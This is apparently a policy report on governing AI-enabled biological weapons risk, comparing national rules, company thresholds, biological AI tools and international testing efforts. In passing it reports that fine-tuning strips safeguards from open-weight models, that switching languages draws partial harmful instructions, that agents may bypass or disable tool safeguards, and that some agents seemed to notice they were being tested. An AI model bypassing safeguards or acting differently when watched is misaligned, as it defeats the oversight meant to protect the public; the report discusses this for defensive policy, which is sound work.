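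The 2024 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework from China's main AI standards body tells developers not to train models on sensitive data from high-risk fields such as biological and chemical weapons (DLA Piper, *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2024). Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds the misuse of CBRN weapons to its list of risks and introduces a scheme for grading risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It warns that extremists or terrorists could exploit AI models to learn how to make such weapons, and acknowledges that broad training data may contain foundational knowledge about them (quoted in China Daily). The overlap between ordinary microbiology data and weapons-related data makes the 2024 instruction hard to apply.

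The framework is guidance. China's binding 2023 rules require public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment, but they deal mostly with content. A national standard adds more detailed safety requirements. CSET's translators of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* question how far officials could enforce its stricter measures in a competitive industry.

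| | Legal force | Trigger | Duty relevant to biological risk | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding law with a voluntary code | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Binding | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
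| New York | Binding from January 2027 | As in California | Similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Binding from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As in New York |
| US federal testing | Voluntary | Unpublished | About a month of access before release | None stated |
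| White House accord | Voluntary | Signing it | Monitor biological and chemical threats; use an external evaluator | None |
| UK | No dedicated law | Developer's agreement | Give the AI Security Institute access | None |
| China | Advisory framework and standard | None based on computing power | Keep weapons-related data out of training | None under the framework |

### What companies count as dangerous

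Governments have not set a threshold, so the thresholds that matter most in practice are the ones companies write for themselves. OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology and chemistry since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The company had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and a trial as small as Hong's could not have settled the question, but it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

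Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons risk. CB-1 concerns known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its September 2026 system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets earlier alert levels to give itself time to respond. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post, reports that Google DeepMind was among four companies that said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. The post says OpenAI and especially Anthropic have decent evidence that their safeguards are fairly robust, but it found almost no information about Google DeepMind's.

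In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese developer of open-weight models, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that sets two risk thresholds. The "yellow line" gives early warning, and the "red line" marks an intolerable risk. The laboratory tested leading models and found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risk. Few of China's commercial developers appear to have published comparable thresholds.

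#### One test result under four definitions

Suppose researchers recruit 400 people with basic scientific training and ask them to do a harmless exercise that stands in for making a known toxin. Half have a new AI model and half have only the internet. Forty people with the model succeed (20%), compared with 20 without it (10%). Specialists also find that the model can't help them design anything new. The table applies definitions that the four developers published in 2025 and 2026.

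| Developer | Threshold, in summary | Does the result reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Probably |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Only if the toxin could cause a catastrophe |
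| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | Unclear without an estimate of attempts and harm |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Early warning (yellow line) or intolerable risk (red line) | Probably the yellow line; the red line depends on who could use the model and where |

OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, which makes it easier to reach than the trial suggests. The trial's internet group can use anything published since 2021, including material written with AI, so the model's advantage over 2021 tools is probably larger than the trial measured.

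Applying Google DeepMind's definition requires knowing how many attacks people would attempt and how many deaths each successful one would cause, which the trial can't measure. If ten people a year attempted an attack and the trial's success rates applied to them, the model would add 10 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 1 successful attack a year. That would mean five additional expected deaths a year if each successful attack killed five people, or 50,000 if each killed 50,000. Nobody has reliable figures for either attempts or deaths, so two careful analysts could reach opposite conclusions from the same trial.

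The law would leave the developer to judge the result by its own standards. In California the developer would apply its published framework, and in the EU it would report the result and compare it with risk levels it had chosen. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers company frameworks useful but criticises them for being neither standardised nor compulsory.

Some companies publish refusal rates. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Meta claimed its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests. A refusal rate measures the safeguard, not the model's underlying ability. At 98%, a user who made 100 different requests would still expect about two answers, and whether those answers mattered would depend on what the user had asked.

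### Why biological AI tools escape

The rules compared so far concern general-purpose AI models, and a biological AI tool such as Evo 2 can easily fall outside them. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. For Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about 9.3 trillion DNA letters of training data, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's threshold.

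The EU's AI Act may exclude Evo 2 for reasons besides its threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model normally needs more than 10²³ operations of training, which Evo 2 exceeds about twentyfold. It must also generate language, images or video and handle a wide range of tasks, whereas Evo 2 generates DNA. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines list weather models as an example of what probably falls outside the rules, but allow exceptions where a model shows "significant generality". The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

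A lower threshold for biology would help only a little. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025), so Evo 2 would have had to meet the order's reporting requirements. However, a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion letters would need only about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of that threshold. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found reported figures between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations, and concludes that the quality and availability of data limit biological AI models more than computing power does. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* makes a similar point about small models trained further on detailed biological data.

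The compute thresholds will cover many more general-purpose models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. Small biological tools would still fall below them, however capable they became.

#### How many tools have safeguards

Epoch AI collected 1,196 AI models in biology released since about September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. The share was 95% among the leading general-purpose language models and 1.4%, or about 17 tools, among all other models. Roughly a third of those 17 were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences. An earlier survey cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found a similar overall share, 3% of 375 tools.

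These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because many biological tools could do little harm and don't need a safeguard. Epoch AI also relied mostly on language models to extract information from papers, and a developer may have taken precautions without describing them. The assessment behind RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* is more useful because it covers what the tools can do. Of 57 leading tools, it rated 13 as high concern and 15 as needing a closer look, with the other 29 in neither group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to draw on the same assessment when it reports that 61.5% of the high-concern tools were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13, few enough for a regulator to examine individually.

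Such tools need different safeguards from a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that they don't represent a user's intent and can't refuse a request, so protection has to come from outside the model, for example by limiting who may use it. Universities make most of these tools, according to Epoch AI, and a university laboratory rarely has staff to vet users. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database were available solely through an interface the developer controls.

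Rules for general-purpose models may affect biological tools indirectly. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that AI agents can already choose and operate several such tools in tests. A novice who relied on a hosted agent to run these tools would have to get past the agent's safeguards, but a specialist who could run them directly would not.

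### The July 2026 research policy

Research oversight can cover some of this work when AI law does not. In July 2026 the White House ended federal funding for some research abroad and for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the policy covers a plan to create or modify such an agent even if the design came from a computer.

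The policy still allows purely computational research unless it involves an "entity of concern". For example, a federally funded team could train a model on virus genomes and use it to propose a more transmissible variant, but could not then make the variant in the laboratory with federal support. The team could also publish the model, and a privately funded group elsewhere could use it without the same restriction.

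Not banning computer work is defensible, because a ban could stop much vaccine and drug research, and a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. But the policy doesn't control the spread of the design or the model. The White House will convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, and the group could recommend changes. For now, synthesis screening is again the main protection once a design leaves a federally funded laboratory.

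### What developers can do before they release a model

When the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, Anthropic could cut off public access because it ran the models on its own servers. The same order would not have affected copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Filters and account bans don't apply to those copies either.

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a downloaded copy keeps that training. But users can train the copy further, which is called fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that fine-tuning has already removed safeguards from open-weight models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents. The original developer would probably never learn that a user had done this. A government could make removing safeguards illegal, or fine the developer under the EU's rules for systemic risk,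 but neither would restore the safeguards.

The important decisions therefore come before release. A developer can offer a risky tool only to vetted researchers, or keep it on its own servers and share less capable versions. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that developers often make tools open by default, without assessing the risk. Developers can also test what a determined user might achieve with a model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that even this version did not reach its High threshold. This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses, though it shows only what OpenAI's researchers managed with the methods available then.

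#### Leaving out dangerous training data

Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. The results for language models are fairly encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of the text they used to train models. These models withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small by current standards.

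Biological tools may be harder to protect by filtering their training data, because the missing data is often in public databases. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Epoch AI warns that once a developer shares a model's weights, further training can restore an ability that filtering removed. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this on Evo 2 in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and found that fine-tuning recovered some of the lost ability. The recovered ability was weak. On a task of predicting how a virus might evade immunity, the altered model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

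Filtering also hinders legitimate users, since a model with little information about human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines against them. A developer could publish the filtered version and keep a full one for vetted scientists, but it would then have to run an access programme, which few university laboratories could afford to do.

So far, restoring a filtered ability has taken both expertise and data, so novices are unlikely to do it. The Frontier Model Forum expects this barrier to weaken because general-purpose AI agents may increasingly be able to help users recreate abilities that developers removed, or approximate a restricted tool using published papers and open-source software. How effective filtering is for a biological tool could then depend on the safeguards on those separate agents.

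## Which international bodies are trying to bring AI safety rules together?

AI developers test their models for biological risk in different ways and judge the results against thresholds they set themselves. Several international bodies are trying to make these practices more alike. They include a series of summits, a network of national AI institutes, two UN bodies and groups that work mainly on biology. None of them can order a developer to test a model or withhold it, so their influence depends on governments and companies using what they produce.

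### The summits

| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | What governments agreed on biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Biotechnology is an area of particular concern |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | In a separate statement, help with biological weapons counts as a severe risk |
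| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Nothing specific |

None of these declarations is binding. Governments came closest to a common rule on biology at Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU signed the separate statement. They agreed that a model would pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work on shared thresholds before the Paris summit, but that summit produced none. By the New Delhi summit, the emphasis had shifted to access and economic benefits, and the companies' new pledges there covered data on AI use and testing in more languages.

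### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and the total later rose to 20. They promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds for intolerable risks, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

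Ten months after that deadline, 12 of the 20 had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, listed six companies with no framework in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight failures, including all three Chinese signatories. However, 17 Chinese developers made parallel voluntary commitments in 2024, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

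Publication is also the easiest promise to check, and at most 60% of the signatories kept it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they accept may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word, so nobody can calculate a similar figure for the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

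Earlier voluntary pledges had mixed results. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Those priorities are bad for biology, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

The Seoul commitments helped make biology a standard subject of company policy. The published frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with hacking and loss of human control. But some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had frameworks before Seoul, so the summit was only partly responsible.

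### The network of national AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes that test AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in late 2025, when the UK became its coordinator.

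UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight general principles that members have agreed on. For example, evaluators should state the purpose of a test beforehand, report how uncertain the result is, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. The members could not agree on how much to disclose about dangerous abilities. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, which is for independent evaluators and is not binding on members.

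#### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests, and the first shows why common methods matter. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same set of school mathematics problems. Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

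On a reading test, the US scored the model at 82.7 and the UK at 73.3, largely because the US testers had spent more time improving their instructions to it. Both scores are valid, since the UK score is closer to what a casual user would get and the US score is closer to what a determined user would get. The US score matters more for biological risk, but institutes would have to agree on how much effort to put into their instructions.

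In early 2025, Singapore led the second test, which checked whether safeguards work in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that members newly translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The two models tested were generally somewhat less safe in other languages than in English, though their results were within about 10–15% of those in English. In Kiswahili, Malay and some other languages, they sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. An attacker could exploit this weakness by switching languages, but no network member has published a test of it for biology.

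The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 fraud and privacy tasks in each language. The larger of two models passed 46% of them on average, and the smaller passed 23%. The failure rates overstate dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing or botching a harmless task.

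Two other AI models scored the same tasks. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The models were usually too lenient. Some agents also seemed to realise they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently in real use.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Canada's inclusion means that national wealth cannot fully explain the division of work. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. But a government that can't repeat a test has to take the result on trust, which would make it harder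 to base a shared rule on that result.

#### Tests in biology

None of the three exercises included biology, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. The closest equivalent came before the October 2024 release of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the American and British institutes ran separate but complementary tests of the model in biology and other fields and gave Anthropic their findings. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American institute found that the model mostly did much worse than human experts on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, but sometimes did better than them when it had access to bioinformatics software. The British institute did not publish its biology findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the two institutes' results agreed.

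The two institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 in biology as well. OpenAI says the institutes have also jointly tried to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse, and that this led to practical improvements. This is one of the few cases where cooperation between governments appears to have changed a product, though the evidence comes from OpenAI. In 2026 the institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, but that assessment covered hacking.

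Tests for biological threats may also become more alike because governments hire the same people to develop them. The EU's AI Office chose a group that includes SecureBio, and SecureBio (2026) notes that it had already won a similar contract from the American institute. If the contracts allow SecureBio to reuse its methods, the results could be easier to compare, but the EU and the US could also miss the same danger.

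### The expert report and the United Nations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the closest there is to an agreed account of the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers. The report finds that general-purpose models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. It also stresses that the real-world effect is uncertain because attackers still face practical obstacles. It deliberately recommends no policies. The United States backed the first edition, in 2025, but not this one.

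The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to every UN member, and its first two sessions were planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

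Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can create duties. The panel's reports have to be "non-prescriptive", and each Dialogue leads to a summary by its co-chairs. Their mandates also exclude military uses of AI, which leaves state weapons programmes to the BWC. The Dialogue's main advantage is that China, India and most African countries can take part, whereas the network of institutes includes neither China nor India and only one African country. The Dialogue is unlikely to design a biological test because its membership is so broad, but it could give countries outside the network a say in how others use the results.

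### The bodies that start from biology

Apart from the OPCW's advisers and the groups that set DNA screening standards, three organisations approach the problem from biology, the largest of which is WHO. Its 2022 framework on responsible use of the life sciences is voluntary advice for governments, research institutions and funders. WHO has since turned it into an online questionnaire, the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, with one version for countries and another for institutions. According to UNIDIR, users answer step by step and receive a risk score and a list of priorities. This could help a health ministry that doesn't know where to begin, although governments may rate themselves too favourably.

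According to RAND, experts at the 2025 workshop in Paris suggested using organisations such as WHO and UN institutes as contact points between AI developers, biologists and governments. That became harder in January 2026, when the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, left WHO.

NTI's AIxBio Global Forum has more than 25 members, who are individual experts rather than official government representatives. Their affiliations include Google DeepMind, the DNA company Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University and research centres in Africa, India and Singapore. The forum has published a statement on the risks and regular surveys of new technology. It is hard to point to a rule that changed as a result. In its summary of the spring 2026 survey, NTI warns that progress is outpacing governance.

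Its most relevant project is a new working group on biological testing, which NTI runs with the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. The group includes experts from China, the EU, the UK and the US who carry out such tests. They plan to agree on shared terms and the minimum details every report should include, and to work out when two results can be compared. NTI explains that readers may otherwise attribute to a model a difference caused by the test method. The conventions will be voluntary, but the group includes Chinese evaluators, which the official network does not, and it can ask for details of methods without asking for dangerous material.

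Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's papers classify biological tests by method and subject, list possible safeguards and discuss where to set thresholds. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure so that developers do not publish details that could help an attacker.

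In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called for testing AI agents and biological tools in combination, since each might look safe alone. It cited experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable a tool's safeguards, and concluded that protection has to cover the model, the agent software and the tool together. The forum's members run the most advanced models, so they could adopt a common method quickly. However, its papers are only advice, and GovAI found that developers' methods still differ. Companies also have an interest in a test that their own products pass.

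### What a common biological test would need

Institutes in two countries would need to test a new model on the same tasks, under the same conditions, before they could rely on each other's findings about whether it gives dangerous uplift. For example, access to bioinformatics software made a large difference in the American test of Claude, so their results might not be comparable if only one institute supplied it.

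The institutes would also need to use the same comparison group. Suppose 20% of novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise with the new model, 16% with last year's model and 10% with only the internet. One institute could report that the new model doubles the success rate (20 ÷ 10 = 2), while the other could report an increase of a quarter (20 ÷ 16 = 1.25). Both would be right, but only the first result might trigger stronger safeguards. The participants' training would have to match as well.

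Scoring can change the result even if everything else is the same. Suppose specialists read 200 answers and judge 60 of them (30%) to be hazardous. An automated scorer that misses a quarter of those would find 45 (22.5%). If the two countries had agreed to act at 25%, only the country using specialists would act. The scorers in the third joint test disagreed with people often enough that institutes would need specialists to check at least a sample of the answers.

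Sharing the material is the hardest part. In mathematics, the institutes could exchange code and full transcripts, and they found their error by doing so. A transcript of a successful biological test might contain the information that the safeguards are meant to withhold. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because developers could train on them, deliberately or not. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method but not about hazardous datasets.

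Institutes could find most technical errors with harmless stand-in tasks, then run the sensitive tasks separately. They could also compare new models with the same older ones, as the American and British institutes did with Claude. If both found that a new model was far better than GPT-4o, they would have some reason to trust each other without exchanging questions. But this would show only relative progress, and two secret tests could agree while measuring different things. For greater confidence, a few cleared specialists from each country could examine the full results in a secure facility. Allies that already share intelligence could arrange this fairly easily, but it would be much harder for the United States and China, since each might suspect the other of using the test to learn about weapons or to expose weaknesses in its models.

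### Statements without duties?

Critics say these bodies issue statements and postpone obligations. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The record since then largely supports him. Eight signatories missed the deadline without penalty, the planned shared thresholds never appeared, and two years of joint testing have not produced a published exercise in biology.

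Defenders reply that shared measurement has to come before shared rules. The mathematics test partly supports them. If three friendly governments could get different scores from the same model on school arithmetic, a treaty that banned models above a certain biological score would have applied differently in each country. Voluntary work can also become law later. The EU's code of practice and the American state laws require developers to have safety frameworks much like those companies promised at Seoul, so a pledge that eight companies ignored now has legal force in some of the largest markets.

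But measurement alone doesn't lead to rules. The BWC protocol failed despite the VEREX study. The United States rejected it, largely for reasons that a better technical study would not have resolved. Governments could also reject a common biological test if they disliked its implications for their own companies.

The defenders' argument also applies only to rules that depend on a score. Governments don't need a common measure of uplift to require developers to report serious incidents, protect model weights from theft or give an institute access before release. The EU already requires incident reporting and weight protection from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Other members of the network could do the same while their scientists work on the test.

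## Why do national strategies pull apart?

Governments could agree on incident reporting and basic screening of DNA orders without better science, but few have. A common rule often conflicts with something a government wants more, such as a lead over a rival or secrecy for its own defensive research. Some of these conflicts are harder to resolve than others, but governments have sometimes set each of them aside.

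### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States wants to depend less on Chinese biotechnology. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, will stop federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", or paying for them through contracts, grants or loans. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) explains that the Act names no companies. The Act relies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and on a second list, which the White House budget office is due to publish by 18 December 2026. If agencies use all the time the Act allows, the prohibitions will begin in mid to late 2028, with exemptions for existing arrangements until about 2033.

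On 22 October 2026 the US Treasury proposed a rule that would prohibit certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology. A bill in Congress would extend government screening to licensing deals. Its sponsors compare American dependence on Chinese biotechnology to dependence on Chinese rare earths.

These restrictions could weaken Chinese suppliers' commercial incentive to meet American screening standards. The BIOSECURE Act defines services broadly, probably including custom DNA. Since the screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, a listed company might have only about a year to benefit from certification, apart from any exempt contracts. BGI, a Chinese member of the industry's screening consortium, is at risk because the Pentagon put it on its list in 2022.

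But the two industries are hard to separate. In a 2024 survey of 124 biopharmaceutical companies by their trade association, 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer, and 52% said moving production of a marketed drug could take two to eight years. The companies had an interest in making the change look slow, but Congress took the problem seriously enough to include the long exemption. The courts have also limited the restrictions. The Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a major contractor to American drug companies, in June 2026 and removed it in November to comply with a court order, though the Pentagon can list the company again.

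#### What the AI dialogue has produced

The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Four days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification.

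The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Besides this unwritten principle, the talks have so far produced a forum and a plan for a channel. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

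Neither government appears to have put biology on the agenda for the September talks. The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026) reported that American officials wanted to discuss cyberattacks and distillation (training a model on the output of another company's model). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions bioweapons as a danger that concerns both countries, but does not attribute this to either government. It also quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Biology could come up in that exchange, since developers' tests commonly include it.

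AI-enabled biological risks have come up in unofficial talks between the US and China. Brookings' *From Geneva*, an interview with R. David Edelman, covers both countries' concerns about these risks. Edelman spent seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security.

#### What China says it wants

Chinese leaders say they want to cooperate on AI safety, but they give few details. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The article does not mention biology or the incident channel. Xinhua's report on the New York talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and lists no topics. A commentary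 from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, written after the leaders' May summit, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

China objects to measures it sees as attempts to slow its development. Its foreign ministry described calls by American technology leaders to pace AI as "fear-mongering". China's foreign and commerce ministries also objected when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip rules and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relationship.

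China has long called for a legally binding verification protocol on biological weapons, which the United States has opposed since 2001. China therefore does not reject outside checks in principle, but supporting a protocol has committed it to little while American opposition made one unlikely.

#### Does rivalry prevent a deal on DNA screening?

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

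ChinaTalk considers DNA screening an exception because a country that makes its own suppliers screen orders is safer even if its rival does nothing, whereas a country that keeps an arms control agreement can lose its advantage to one that cheats. Each government could therefore start screening alone, show the other what it had done and build trust over time. ChinaTalk adds that screening would hardly slow a country's biotechnology, because ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years. China might find customer checks easier, since it already verifies the identity of most of its population.

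If ChinaTalk is right, rivalry can't be the main reason that neither country requires every supplier to screen. It is more of an obstacle to the next step, in which each country would accept the other's certificates and warn the other's suppliers about suspicious customers.

### When and how to regulate

The European Union tends to legislate before a harm occurs, and its single market gives it an economic reason to do so. If each of its 27 members wrote its own law on AI or synthetic DNA, companies would have to follow 27 sets of rules. The EU also has few leading AI developers, so much of the direct cost of its AI rules falls on foreign companies. European businesses may still bear some of the burden if those companies raise prices or delay new products.

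Most leading AI developers are American, so strict US rules would first affect the country's own companies. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. For biology, the US government relies on funding conditions partly because it pays for so much research and can change grant terms without a new law.

China controls AI services at home but lets its companies publish powerful models worldwide, probably partly for commercial reasons. American chip restrictions make it harder for Chinese companies to serve foreign customers from their own data centres, and some of those customers would not send confidential data to a Chinese server. They can run an open-weight model on their own hardware and keep their data. Wide use abroad also makes other countries more likely to build on Chinese technology. China's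 security assessments can stop a company from offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, but they do not affect copies of the model in other countries.

China has also sought partners for its approach. According to Asia Times (2026), it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. The partnerships give those countries an alternative if American or European conditions seem too strict. Chinese state media and commentators made the partisan claim that the partnerships had frightened the Trump administration into asking for talks.

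#### The American argument over open-weight models

Americans disagree about whether developers should publish their most capable models. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models but found too little evidence to restrict them. The same year, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic misuse. Opponents, including Meta, argued that it would discourage open release, because a developer can't control what others do with a downloaded model. The governor vetoed the bill. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, partly in the hope that other countries would adopt American ones.

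Commercial interests also divide the companies. A developer that sells access to its model would lose sales by giving the weights away, while chipmakers and cloud providers gain when more people can run a model themselves.

Supporters of open release can argue that restrictions would only send users to Chinese models, while opponents can argue that a model can't be withdrawn once it is published. Which argument is stronger depends on how far ahead the new model is. Releasing an American model adds little risk if a published Chinese model is already about as capable in biology, but the existence of weaker Chinese models doesn't justify publishing an American model that is well ahead of them.

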